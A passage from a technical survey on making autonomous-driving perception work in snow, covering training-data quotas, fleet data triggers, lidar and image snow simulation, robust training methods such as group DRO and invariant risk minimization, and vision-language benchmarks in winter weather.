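With p = 0.5 and equal values of σ², a condition that makes up 10% of use should get 19% of the training data. If σ² is four times as large for snow as for clear weather, the share rises to 37%. Under either assumption, a training set of 110,000 images would need at least 20,000 snowy ones, which is why "only snow" comes out best in the table.

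The exact share matters less than the formula suggests. In the experiment with animals and vehicles, overall error rose sharply only when animals made up less than about 10% or more than about 80% of the training images. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly found that many mixes come close to the best accuracy. They used a mathematical model with four groups, such as images with and without a pedestrian in snow and in clear weather, and calculated the average accuracy over the groups for 117,649 mixes. The balanced mix reached 92.1%, and a tenth of all mixes reached at least 91.8%. A team that collects fewer winter images than planned because the winter was mild may therefore lose very little accuracy.

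There is evidence on the other side. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) reports that models did better when the weighted training mix came closer to the test distribution. It cites the bound

test error ≤ training error + D

where D is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of cases. In the running example D is at least 9.9 points, the difference between 0.1% and 10% snow. But the bound compares distributions and leaves out the random error from having few examples, which is what oversampling reduces. A team can satisfy both by collecting 37% snow and then giving each snowy image less weight in training. In theory, at least, an exact match is not always best: Pérez-Guijarro (2025), in *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing*, proves this for efficient learning programs,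 given a standard assumption from cryptography.

The best quotas depend on σ² and p, which nobody knows in advance, so Rolf and colleagues propose estimating them from a small pilot sample. They tried this on 2,500 reviews from each of two book genres, and chose the next batch to minimize the worse genre's predicted error. On average, this gave the worse genre a lower error than equal shares or population shares did, without raising the overall error. But the recommended share varied a lot between pilot samples, so one based on a pilot of 100 snowy images would be little more than a guess.

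### Searching a fleet's recordings for snow

Filling a quota by hand is slow when the condition is rare. Engineers can instead program the fleet's vehicles to upload data automatically when certain events occur, such as the wheels slipping, the wipers running in below-freezing temperatures, or the camera and lidar giving conflicting results for an object.

Even an imperfect trigger helps a great deal. Suppose one image in a thousand shows snow, and a trigger saves 90% of snowy images and 1% of the others. From a million images, it saves 900 with snow and 9,990 without. Only about 8% of the saved images show snow, but labelling 10,000 of them yields about 830 snowy images, compared with about ten from 10,000 images chosen at random.

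The 100 snowy images the trigger misses are unlikely to be a random tenth of the snowy images. If the trigger is a snow classifier trained on bright daytime snow, it will tend to miss grey slush and snow at night, and the data it collects will look complete without them.

In active learning, the detector runs on unlabelled images, people label those where its confidence is lowest, and the team retrains it and repeats the cycle. This avoids spending money on labelling more easy pictures of dry roads. As with uploads triggered by low confidence, though, an image in which the detector confidently misses a pedestrian never reaches the annotators. Labelling images on which several detectors disagree catches some of these cases, unless the detectors all share a shortcut. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2022) write in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* that the usual loop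 of collecting and retraining is hard to apply to bad weather because there are so few samples.

Images chosen this way are also unsuitable for measuring accuracy, because the team picked ones the detector struggled with. The team can guard against this by spending part of the labeling budget on a random sample. If 1,000 of the 10,000 labels go to images drawn at random and none shows a kind of scene that the triggers missed, the team can be 95% confident that such scenes make up less than about 0.3% of what the fleet encounters. The random images also show how often each trigger fires, so the team can estimate the chance that each of the other images was selected.

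### One winter in one city

The label "snow" covers conditions that have little in common. Slush is dark, hides lane markings and sprays onto the sensors. Clear ice is nearly invisible to a camera but changes how the car brakes. In a whiteout, the road, the verge and the sky are the same colour. A ploughed road may be bare and black, with a snowbank covering one lane and pedestrians walking in the road because nobody has cleared the pavement.

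A city with dry, cold winters may get plenty of powder and almost no slush, while a coastal city may get the reverse. Data recorded in a single winter also includes only that year's storms. This is a reason to test in several cold cities, as Waymo does.

Survey statisticians have a formula for how much information is lost when cases come in clusters. If n images come from drives of m images each, and r is the correlation between images from the same drive, the sample is worth about

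n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

unrelated images. With r = 0.1, an invented value, 2,000 images from 20 drives are worth about 180, while 2,000 images from 200 drives are worth about 1,050. A quota should therefore set a minimum number of drives and of separate storms as well as a number of images. The formula still assumes that the drives are a fair sample of winter driving. If they all took place in one city, it says nothing about the next one.

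### How a program adds snow to a lidar scan

Simulation can fill data quotas for weather that was too rare during collection. Hahner and colleagues take a real lidar scan made in clear weather, in which people have already labelled the cars, and calculate what the sensor would have recorded in falling snow.

The program scatters snowflakes around the sensor as opaque spheres, with sizes and numbers that depend on the snowfall rate. For each laser beam, it finds the flakes in the way and the fraction of the beam that each one blocks. The strength of each echo is proportional to

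reflectivity × fraction of the beam / distance²

and the program keeps only the strongest. Suppose a flake 10 metres away reflects 90% of the light that hits it and blocks a tenth of the beam, and a car 50 metres away reflects 30% of the rest. The flake's echo is 0.9 × 0.1 / 10² = 0.0009 and the car's is 0.3 × 0.9 / 50² ≈ 0.0001. The simulated sensor reports a point at 10 metres, and the point on the car disappears.

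A second step simulates wet ground. A thin film of water reflects much of the light away from the sensor, so the program deletes road points whose echo becomes too weak to detect.

Hahner and colleagues applied this simulation to one in ten clear training scans and tested the detectors on real snow. The training and test scans come from one dataset, so a change of sensor is less likely to affect this comparison than most. With the simulation, the average precision (AP) of one detector, PV-RCNN, for cars rose from 39.7 to 41.8 in heavy snowfall and from 45.4 to 45.7 in clear weather. Across seven detectors, the gain in heavy snowfall ranged from 0.5 to 2.1 points.

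These gains are small but consistent, and they depend on accurate physics. An older simulation, LISA, weakens every point according to its distance instead of calculating which beams hit a snowflake. It helped only one of the seven detectors in heavy snowfall. Simulating fog instead of snow lowered PV-RCNN's score to 38.2.

### The ReaLiTy experiment

Anand, Lohani and colleagues (2026) report much larger gains in *ReaLiTy and LADS*. Their program, ReaLiTy, uses LISA to add false points and remove real ones, then uses a neural network to adjust each point's intensity, the strength of its echo. They turned clear scans from KITTI, recorded around Karlsruhe, into snowy ones, trained PV-RCNN on different mixtures of scans, and tested it on real snow from the Canadian dataset CADC.

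The scores are average precision for cars, out of 100. A predicted 3D box counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least 70% of the volume the two boxes cover together.

| Training scans | AP for cars in real snow |
|---|---|
| 4,000 clear KITTI | 6.8 |
| 4,000 KITTI with synthetic snow | 28.4 |
| 2,000 clear KITTI and 2,000 CADC | 32.6 |
| 2,000 KITTI with synthetic snow and 2,000 CADC | 39.5 |
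| 4,000 CADC | 47.9 |

The 41-point difference between the first and last rows may not be due only to the lack of snow in the training data. The sensor, the country and the cars were also new to the detector trained on KITTI, and the experiment has no test on clear-weather CADC-style recordings that would separate the effects of these changes from that of the weather.

Other experiments suggest that snow accounts for the smaller part of the drop. In *Train in Germany, Test in The USA*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained another lidar detector on KITTI and tested it on American data with the same 70% rule. It scored 68.9 on KITTI and 33.7 on a dataset that Lyft recorded in California, also by day and in clear weather. On Waymo's data it scored 12.3, while a detector trained on Waymo's own data scored 67.9. None of these tests involved snow. When Tang and colleagues kept the car and the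 city the same, snow lowered their detector's score by 9.4 points.

Wang and colleagues traced most of the loss to German cars being smaller than American ones. A predicted box in the right place but 12% too small in each dimension covers only 0.88³ ≈ 68% of the true box's volume and counts as a miss. Car size probably doesn't explain all of the loss in Canada, though. With the required overlap lowered to 50%, the detector trained on clear KITTI scans still scored only 14.9, against 53.8 after training on CADC.

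The rise from 6.8 to 28.4 may also partly reflect adaptation to the sensor used in CADC. A companion paper, *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (Anand, Lohani et al., 2026), describes an earlier version of the method. One network adjusts the intensities until a second network can no longer distinguish them from those in 5,000 real CADC scans, with a penalty for straying too far from a physical formula. A network trained this way learns how CADC's sensor measures intensity as well as how weather affects it. ReaLiTy's network probably learned from CADC too.

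The companion paper includes a control that the ReaLiTy experiment lacks, a detector trained on a smaller number of real scans alone. The synthetic scans here come from VoxelScape, a fully simulated dataset:

| Training scans | AP for cars in real snow |
|---|---|
| 4,000 synthetic, learned intensity | 6.0 |
| 2,000 CADC | 29.6 |
| 2,000 CADC and 2,000 synthetic, physics only | 30.4 |
| 2,000 CADC and 2,000 synthetic, learned intensity | 37.7 |
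| 4,000 CADC | 45.2 |

Adding 2,000 synthetic scans with learned intensity raised the score by 8.2 points, about half the gain from adding 2,000 more real scans. Adding scans based on physics alone raised it by less than one point, in line with the small gains from simulating falling snow. The simulated scans failed as a replacement for real snow, with a score of 6.0. ReaLiTy's score of 28.4 may have been so much higher because it used real scans of streets as its starting point.

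The scores for CADC training probably flatter real data as well, because the training and test snow fell on the same three days.

### Synthetic snow in photographs

Camera images have no echoes to calculate, so programs have to add the weather to the picture. The simplest method whitens a photograph's bright areas, reduces its colour and draws snowflakes on top. Shapiro, Showgan and Mullick (2025), in *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions*, compared such edits with a more elaborate method. They recorded drives in the driving simulator CARLA and replayed them in fog, in rain and at night, with every car and pedestrian in the same place. A network trained on the paired images learned to convert real photographs taken in clear conditions to these adverse ones. The converted photographs can keep their original labels because the objects in them have not moved.

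The CARLA simulator had no snow, so the researchers used an image generator with a prompt describing a snowy scene full of blowing flakes. Because such generators distort small objects, the researchers blended the output with the original simulated picture. They gave the generated image a weight of 90% for buildings and vegetation but only 10% for cars. The blended scene therefore has snow on the trees and hardly any on the cars.

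On real snowy images from ACDC, the Swiss dataset, a model that labels every pixel scored 77.0 after training on clear images and 77.9 after training on the final mixture of synthetic images. It scored 77.8 with simple edits alone and 82.5 with real bad-weather images. The elaborate mixture improved the score by about a sixth as much as real bad-weather images did, and barely more than the simple edits.

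A further experiment by Shapiro and colleagues is easy to mistake for a result about synthetic images, but it used real ones. They trained an object detector on clear ACDC images plus real images of one other condition:

| Added to the clear images | AP in fog | AP in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Fog | 44.60 | 39.78 |
| Night | 46.15 | 37.44 |
| Rain | 51.06 | 40.96 |
| Snow | 51.35 | 44.48 |
| All four | 53.02 | 47.02 |

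Among the single weather conditions, snowy images gave the best results in snow, but foggy images gave the worst results in fog, almost 7 points below snowy ones. Weather alone probably doesn't explain this. The sets also differ in the size and kinds of objects they contain, and the snowy and rainy images may have offered more useful examples of cars and people. The table gives no score for clear images alone, so it doesn't show whether the foggy ones helped at all. It does show that images collected for one condition can help in another, and that the combination worked best in both snow and fog.

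### Effects that nobody modelled

Simulation is especially useful for conditions that are dangerous, slow or impossible to record. A simulator can produce a thousand exactly labeled scenes of a child running in front of a car on an icy road at night, without endangering anyone. It can also show the same street and the same traffic with and without snow, which real recording can't do, and it can fill quotas for conditions that have no real recordings. The lidar results suggest that synthetic scans are most useful when combined with some real scans recorded in snow.

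The main objection is that a simulator reproduces only the effects its makers modelled. The program by Hahner and colleagues simulates falling flakes and wet ground, but not parked cars buried in snow, lanes narrowed by snowbanks or sensors covered with frozen slush. Networks trained on real recordings partly avoid this problem because they can learn effects that nobody modelled, but only those present in the recordings.

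More synthetic images of the same kind cannot correct such an omission, and a test on images from the same program will not reveal it, because those images lack the effect too. Real snowy recordings are therefore especially valuable as test data, even for a team that has too few of them to train on.

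## Training methods for conditions the data lack

A team with too few recordings of snow can also change how it trains the detector on the data it has. Which method it chooses depends on whether it has a few labelled snowy images, unlabelled snowy images, labelled images from several other conditions, or only clear-weather images.

| What the team has | Method | A typical way it fails |
|---|---|---|
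| Some labelled snow | Weighting, or training for the worst group | The network memorises the few snowy images |
| Unlabelled snow | Domain adaptation, or adaptation during use | The change of season also changes how common each answer is |
| Labels from several other conditions | Invariant risk minimization | A shortcut works equally well in all of them |
| Clear images only | Features from a large pretrained model | The pretraining data lacked the condition too |

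### Why weights fade in large networks

Importance weights, such as the weight of 100 given to each snowy image in the running example, help a simple model by moving its unavoidable mistakes to cases that matter less. A large network can often fit every training image, so the weights have no training mistakes to move.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to separate 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, giving one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to that number. On a typical test image, 82% of the differently weighted networks gave the same answer, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their random seed. The weights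 clearly had little lasting effect, although the 82% figure is somewhat inflated because it compares majority votes of nine networks each.

The usual penalty for classifiers explains why. For an example that the network already gets right, the penalty is close to e^(−m), where m is the margin, a measure of how far the output lies on the correct side. With a weight w, this becomes

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − ln w))

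A weight of 100 therefore has the same effect as lowering the margin by ln 100 ≈ 4.6. This matters while margins are around 5. But once the model classifies every example correctly, training can always reduce the penalty by making all the margins larger, and at a margin of 500, lowering it by 4.6 has little effect.

Suppose a feature x has the value 1 for a snowy image with a pedestrian and −1 for a clear image of an empty road. The images have weights of 100 and 1, and the model's output is a × (x − b), so b is the boundary between "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". For a given steepness a, the weighted penalty is lowest near b = −ln(100)/(2a). When a is 5, the boundary is at −0.46, shifted well towards the clear image. When a has grown to 500, the boundary is at −0.005, almost exactly where it would be without weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) analyse the same effect formally in *Understanding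 the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

Anything that stops the margins from growing preserves some of the weighting's effect. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, and early stopping both did this, but dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. The strength of the correction then depends on the size of the penalty or the number of passes, and a team has no obvious way to choose either to match a weight of 100.

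In practice the problem may be milder than the experiment suggests. Developers usually fine-tune a language model like the one Byrd and Lipton tested for three or four passes, and the effect of extreme weights took more than 100 passes to settle. Byrd and Lipton also weighted animal classes, not weather conditions. Unlike weighting, removing examples from one class did change the networks' predictions. A team could therefore discard clear-weather images, although in the running example that would leave only 1,000 images.

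Weights remain useful for choosing a model's settings. Kimura and Hino describe a form of cross-validation that multiplies each held-out error by its importance weight, so mistakes on held-out snowy images count 100 times. The network has not trained on those images, so its errors on them don't fall to zero. The survey also cites experiments in which these weighted error estimates were consistently too low, and they would be very noisy with only a handful of snowy validation images.

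### Training for the worst group

A team can also train for the condition in which the model does worst. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the training data into groups and choose the model parameters θ by

minimise over θ: the largest, over all groups g, of the average penalty of model θ on group g

This protects against any mixture of the groups, because a model's average penalty on a mixture can't exceed its penalty on the worst group. The team has to label each training image with its group, such as "snow with a pedestrian", but the model doesn't use these labels when the car is driving.

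The algorithm keeps a weight q for each group, and these weights sum to 1. It draws an example, multiplies the weight of that example's group by e^(η × penalty), where η is a small step size, and rescales the weights. It then adjusts the model by a step proportional to that group's weight. Suppose the penalty stays at 1.0 for snow and 0.1 for clear images, η is 0.1, and both weights start at 0.5. After ten examples from each group, the weight for snow is 0.71. As the model improves on snow, the balance shifts back.

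Sagawa and colleagues compared this with ordinary training and with drawing each group equally often. The figures are accuracy in the worst group, in per cent:

| Task | Smallest group | Ordinary training | Equal groups | Worst-group training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type (Waterbirds) | 56 of 4,795 images | 63.7 | 88.0 | 91.4 |
| Hair colour in portraits | 1,387 of 162,770 images | 47.8 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
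| Relation between two sentences | 1,521 of 206,175 pairs | 66.4 | 64.8 | 77.7 |

The gains are large, and average accuracy fell by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. For the two image tasks, however, most of the improvement came from sampling the groups equally often. Rebalancing also produced a large gain in Kumar's 2026 experiment on Waterbirds, so this simpler method is still worth trying first.

Worst-group training fails if the network fits its training data perfectly, because the loss is then near zero in every group and there is no worst group to improve. With standard settings, its accuracy on the worst group of portraits was 100% in training but 41.1% in testing, the same test accuracy as ordinary training. With a much stronger L2 penalty, its test accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7%, while ordinary training with the same penalty reached 37.8%.

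Small groups have a further disadvantage, since a network can memorise 100 images more easily than 99,900. Sagawa and colleagues add C/√n to the penalty of a group with n examples, where C is a constant to be tuned. With C = 1, this adds 0.1 for the snowy images in the running example and 0.003 for the clear ones. The adjustment raised the worst-group score on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%.

Some snowy images are unreadable whatever the model does, a problem that these tasks mostly lack. If the penalty in snow can't fall below 0.5, the formula does nothing to keep the penalty on clear roads below 0.5. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) describes versions that subtract a baseline from each group's penalty so that noisy groups don't dominate. A team could use the lowest penalty it has achieved in each condition as the baseline, but it may not know how low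 the penalty in snow can go.

These methods don't help with a condition that has no examples, because it can't form a group. A team with only clear and rainy images can train for whichever condition the model handles worse, but the guarantee covers only mixtures of those two conditions.

### Learning from unlabelled snow

After the first snowfall, a fleet can collect thousands of snowy images in a day, but labelling them takes much longer. Domain adaptation uses these unlabelled images together with labelled images taken in clear weather.

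One well-known method, the domain-adversarial neural network (DANN), has three parts. A feature network Φ turns each image into a list of numbers, a classifier h predicts the label from those numbers, and a second classifier d tries to tell from the same numbers whether the image is clear or snowy. Training solves

minimise over Φ and h, maximise over d: label penalty of h on clear images − β × source penalty of d on all images

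Training adjusts the classifier d to reduce its penalty and the feature network to increase that penalty. This removes the information d uses to recognise snow, while the feature network keeps what h needs to find pedestrians in the clear images. The constant β sets the balance between these two aims. CORAL, a simpler method, only matches the averages and covariances of the features between conditions.

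Making features look alike across conditions reduces the term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound for how differently two rules can behave in the two conditions. It does not guarantee that one rule based on the new features works in both. For example, the features of snow-covered pedestrians could still match those of signposts in clear images.

Matching also fails when the answers change in frequency. In the earlier example of city and highway images, 40% of the clear images contain a pedestrian but only 1% of the snowy ones do. If the features have exactly the same distribution in both sets, the classifier must predict "pedestrian" equally often in both. If that share is p, the error is at least |p − 0.40| on clear images and at least |p − 0.01| on snowy ones, so the two errors add up to at least 39 percentage points. A classifier that is perfect on clear images would be wrong on at least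 39% of the snowy ones. Arjovsky and colleagues object more generally that the true cause of an answer may be more or less common in a new condition, and that forcing its distribution to match destroys useful information.

If only the frequency of the answers has changed, unlabelled images are enough to estimate the new frequency. Kimura and Hino describe a method that does this from a classifier's known error rates. Suppose a summer test shows that a classifier flags 90% of images with a cyclist and 5% of those without, and in January it flags 10% of all images. If q is the true share with a cyclist in January,

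0.90q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.10

and q is about 5.9%. If cyclists appeared in 20% of the summer images, the team would give those images a weight of 0.29. But the calculation assumes that cyclists in January look the way they did in summer. If snow lowers the detection rate from 90% to 50%, the same 10% of flagged images means that cyclists appear in 11% of the images, nearly twice the estimate.

### Adapting during use

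The software can also adjust its model while the car is driving. Many networks rescale each internal feature by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, both taken from the training data. The software can instead compute both from the most recent images, without labels.

A feature that measures brightness might have an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 in summer. A person in a dark coat has a value of 0.2, which becomes −2 after rescaling. In snow, reflected light raises the average to 0.7 and the coat to 0.5, while the standard deviation stays at 0.1. Rescaling with the summer average would give the coat a value of +1, brighter than average. Rescaling with the snow values gives −2 again, so the rest of the network can work as before.

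However, the recent images may be a poor sample. For example, a car waiting behind a white lorry on a dry road would compute its averages from images of the lorry. These averages also can't restore a pedestrian hidden from the camera by falling snow.

Other methods retrain the model on its own most confident outputs, which can reinforce its mistakes. If the model confidently labels a snow-covered pedestrian as a snowbank, it will train on that wrong label. Adaptation also complicates approval, since the safety team tested one version of the model and the car is now running another. A company could adapt a copy on its own servers and test it on labelled snow data before sending it to the cars, but adaptation was meant to avoid the need for that data.

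### Searching for relationships that stay the same

A company may have no data from snow but good labelled data from several cities, seasons and kinds of weather. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed using the differences between these "environments" to separate shortcuts from stable relationships. They object to shuffling all the data together before training because this discards information about where each example came from. If a feature predicts the answer in 80% of cases in one country and 90% in another, the variation suggests that the feature may fail elsewhere.

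Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for features on which the same final classifier is the best one in every environment. Solving that exactly is difficult, so they fix the final classifier as multiplication by w = 1 and penalise a model f if a slightly different w would do better in some environment:

minimise over f: the sum over environments e of [R_e(f) + β × (slope of R_e(w × f) at w = 1)²]

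Here R_e is the average penalty in environment e. If w = 1 is the best multiplier everywhere, every slope is zero.

An example from the paper uses abstract variables, which a road can illustrate. Let y be how slippery a road is, x₁ the amount of frost and x₂ how much other drivers have slowed down. Frost causes slipperiness and slipperiness causes caution:

y = x₁ + noise with variance s, and x₂ = y + noise with variance 1

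The variance of x₁ is also s, which is 10 in one region and 20 in another. An ordinary regression on the pooled data predicts 0.06x₁ + 0.94x₂, so it relies almost entirely on the other drivers. Its average squared error is 0.94, compared with 15 for the frost rule, y = x₁. On an empty road there are no other drivers, so x₂ is always zero. With s at 15, the regression's error rises to 28, while the frost rule's stays at 15.

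IRM finds the frost rule. For a prediction f = ax₁ + bx₂ and squared error, the slope is zero when the average of (y − f) × f is zero, which works out as

s × (a + 2b − a² − 2ab − 2b²) − b² = 0

This holds for both s = 10 and s = 20 only if b = 0 and a is either 1 or 0. With a = 0, the model always predicts zero and has a larger error, so IRM gives a = 1.

### Where invariance training breaks

In this example, the frost rule is more robust but 16 times less accurate on the training data. If the car never encounters an empty road, the company will have discarded its best predictor without any benefit.

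Researchers soon questioned the method in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) and *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). IRM fails in the example above if s is 10 in both regions. The ordinary regression then has a slope of zero in both and a much smaller error than the frost rule, so IRM selects the regression. IRM would likewise select a detector that finds cars by the shadow underneath them if the training data came from ten equally sunny cities, because more environments help only if the shortcut varies between them.

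The number of training environments required can also be large. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that a relationship that is stable in training will be stable in every environment if there are more than d − r + d/r sufficiently different training environments. Here d is the number of input measurements and r is the number of independent features the model keeps. With 100 measurements and 10 features, that means more than 100 environments. In their experiments, two were often enough. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear models, which include the networks that process camera images.

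"Invariant Risk Minimization" introduced an image test called Colored MNIST, in which a model must tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that identified every digit by its shape would score 75%. Each digit is red or green. The colour matches the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of the test cases. A model that uses only colour scores 85% in training and 10% in the test.

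### Ordinary training was hard to beat

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tests such methods on a common benchmark, DomainBed, which contains seven image datasets, each divided into several conditions. The researchers trained networks on all the conditions but one and tested them on the one left out. They repeated the whole procedure three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in total.

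The table gives accuracy in the unseen condition. For the first three columns of figures, the researchers chose each method's settings using held-out images from the training conditions. For the last column, they used labelled images from the test condition. MMD, like CORAL, matches the distribution of features between training conditions.

| Method | Average of seven collections | Camera traps | Colored MNIST | Colored MNIST, settings chosen on test condition |
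|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 67.0 | 47.2 | 52.0 | 58.5 |
| IRM | 66.0 | 47.9 | 51.8 | 70.2 |
| Worst-group training | 65.5 | 47.0 | 52.0 | 61.2 |
| CORAL | 67.2 | 46.4 | 51.7 | 57.6 |
| MMD | 66.8 | 49.3 | 51.8 | 63.4 |
| DANN | 66.4 | 48.4 | 51.5 | 58.3 |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average, however the researchers chose the settings. Ordinary training also did better than in most earlier papers, probably because the researchers used a larger network, tuned it carefully and randomly varied the images' colour and framing. They note that the other methods might also improve with further work. DANN and CORAL had no images from the test condition here, so the results are weak evidence of how well these two methods work with unlabelled images of snow.

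The last two columns show how much the choice of settings matters. IRM gained 18 points when the researchers could check its settings on the test condition. On held-out images from the training conditions, the colour rule gets 85% and the shape rule 75%, so a team with only those images would pick the wrong model even if IRM had produced the right one. IRM could help a company that has labelled snow data for choosing its settings, but the method was meant to work without such data.

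Later papers give much the same ranking. In *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (2022), ordinary training averages 63.3 on five of the collections, IRM 61.6 and worst-group training 60.9. This only weakly confirms the ranking, because the later papers probably reused the same runs. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports scores for ordinary training that are identical to the decimal. DomainNet alone accounts for 1.4 of the 1.7 points by which IRM trails ordinary training.

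*Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the results are poor because a penalty for unstable features can raise the error on the training data by more than it narrows the gap between that error and the error under new conditions. The paper proposes using the penalty only to choose among models that already fit the training data well.

The more serious challenge is that the benchmarks may be poor tests of these methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz themselves asked why a network trained on photographs should recognise cartoons, and suggested self-driving in different cities as a more realistic task. If shortcuts still help in the "new" conditions, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suspect they do in most leading benchmarks, a method that removes them can't outperform ordinary training. On Colored MNIST, where the shortcut reverses in one condition, *Direct-Effect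 Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* reports 59.9% accuracy in that condition for its own method, compared with 21.1% for ordinary training and 21.5% for IRM.

DomainBed therefore gives a company good reason to start with well-tuned ordinary training and to distrust claims that a special training penalty will fix poor performance in winter. It doesn't show that such penalties are useless where a known shortcut fails. Its networks are small by 2026 standards, and much of the interest has moved to larger models trained on much broader data.

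### Has the pretrained model already seen snow?

A company with only clear driving data can borrow features from a model that someone else has trained on a vast collection of images. It keeps the large model Φ fixed and trains only a small network h on top:

minimise over h: the average penalty of h(Φ(x)) on the clear driving images

If Φ maps a pedestrian in snow and a pedestrian in sunshine to nearly the same features, the predictor h, which uses those features, will work in both conditions. In Mallak and Maalouf's simulator experiment, a driving policy built this way was trained only in summer conditions and completed almost all its drives in snow.

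People disagree about what such results mean. Some think a model trained on enough varied images learns the general appearance of roads and people, and can therefore recognize them in new conditions. Others think the large network has already trained on web pictures of snowy roads, so the conditions are new only to the small network.

The evidence so far fits both readings. The large image-and-text models tested by Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues did not show the reversals found in ordinary networks, but their training data may have included the benchmark images. The hospital signatures in pathology models show that a huge training set doesn't guarantee general features.

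Pretraining the same model twice, once on everything and once on the same number of images without snow, would separate the explanations. The difference between the two scores in snow would measure how much the model owes to having seen it before. The filtering would have to be very thorough. If a web collection had four million snowy pictures and a filter caught 99% of them, 40,000 would remain, 400 times as many as in the running example's training data. (These numbers are invented.)

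For ordinary snow, a company may not care why pretrained features work, as long as they do. The reason matters for conditions that are missing from both the web and the company's own data. Web images are also a selected sample. People post photographs of fresh snow in sunshine more readily than of grey slush at dusk, and few of them photograph the road through a half-frozen sensor cover. If pretrained models succeed mainly because their training data included a condition, they will tend to fail in the conditions that both datasets lack.

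Pretraining on web data that includes snow is evidently not enough for every task. In *ObsDriveBench*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text, on more than 13,000 questions about real drives in bad weather. The questions cover what the sensors can and can't make out, where objects are and which action is safe. Existing models consistently did worse in these conditions. Yan and colleagues then trained their own model, first on labelled examples from normal weather and then on bad-weather data using reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. It improved on all three kinds of question, but this method needs bad-weather data. Yang's (2026) Michigan Technological University dissertation, *Robust Autonomous Driving in Winter Weather*, still lists adapting large pretrained models to extreme weather as future work.

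### Naming the weather and understanding the scene

*Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather* (Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well vision-language models describe winter driving. Its Autonomous Winter Driving Benchmark (AWDB) has 509 dashcam-style clips in four categories, which combine snow or no snow with a hazardous event or none. People wrote a description of each clip and recorded whether it showed winter weather and whether it showed a hazard. The models had to supply the same information in a fixed format.

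The models recognised winter weather with an accuracy of 0.97–0.99, but accidents with only 0.51–0.79. If half the clips contained an accident, a model that always gave the same answer would score 0.50, so the weakest models may have done little better than guessing. With 509 clips, chance could move a score by about 0.04 in either direction, which is far too little to explain the gap between the two tasks.

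Snow is usually visible in every frame, and a white roadside is enough to identify it. Recognising an accident, however, requires following particular vehicles, determining whether they touched and distinguishing a skid from a normal turn. Awad and colleagues gave the models one or five frames per second. At 54 km/h, a car travels 15 metres between frames at the lower rate and 3 metres at the higher one, so a brief collision can fall between two frames. The higher rate generally improved the models' answers, particularly those of open-source models.

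Snow may not be the main reason for the low accident scores. Nexar's *Benchmarking AI for Dashcam Video Understanding*, a company blog post about somewhat older models, describes the same pattern in general dashcam video. All the models handled weather and lighting well, but most detected almost none of the collisions, possibly because accidents are rare in their training video and pictures. *Understanding Real-World Traffic Safety through RoadSafe365 Benchmark* (2026) provides 36,196 labelled clips from dashcams and surveillance cameras, which developers can use for training as well as testing.

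A correct answer about driving in bad weather can also come from a shortcut. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (2026) asked vision-language models whether actions such as using headlights or slowing down were suitable in different weather. The strongest models were right about 76–78% of the time, but all the models did better on night scenes than on clear daytime scenes, which are easier to see. According to the paper, this is because the right answer at night is usually yes. One model, Moondream, scored only 36.6% on clear scenes because it kept recommending precautions that the weather didn't require.

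If the correct answer to four in five questions about night scenes were yes, a model that always answered yes would score 80% on them without using the image. Snowy scenes would probably inflate its score in the same way, since slowing down and keeping a longer distance are nearly always right on a snowy road. A test of whether a model understands the scene also needs snowy clips in which the usual precaution is wrong, such as one where a car brakes hard on ice with a lorry close behind.

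## How driverless taxi services handle snow and floods

A company whose cars do badly in snow can keep them off snowy roads instead of improving the model. An automated vehicle's operational design domain is the set of places, weather and road conditions in which its engineers intend it to drive. A driverless taxi service can narrow this domain quickly because it owns the cars and decides when they take passengers.

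The detector in the running example is wrong on 9.5% of the images in use (5% of clear ones and 50% of snowy ones). If the cars stop whenever it snows, the error falls to 5% without any retraining, and the company gives up a tenth of its driving. In practice some snow arrives before the company can react. If its weather rule avoids nine tenths of the snow, the error is

(0.90 × 5% + 0.01 × 50%) / 0.91 ≈ 5.5%

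The snow that gets past the rule may be harder than average, since it comes from storms that the forecast missed.

### How a pause keeps the data incomplete

A parked car records nothing. Bad-weather rules are one of the stages at which snow drops out of a dataset, and over several years they can create a loop:

1. The company has few recordings of snow, so its model makes many mistakes there, or nobody knows how many it makes.
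2. The company excludes snow from the operational design domain.
3. During the winter, the cars record only clear roads.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the larger collection, in which snow now makes up a smaller share.
5. By the next autumn, the company knows no more about snow than before, so it keeps the restriction.

The table shows the running example over three winters. The fleet adds 100,000 clear-weather images a year, and in the last column test drivers also collect 1,000 snowy ones. The error in snow falls as the number of snowy images grows, by the same rule as in the earlier example of buying extra labels.

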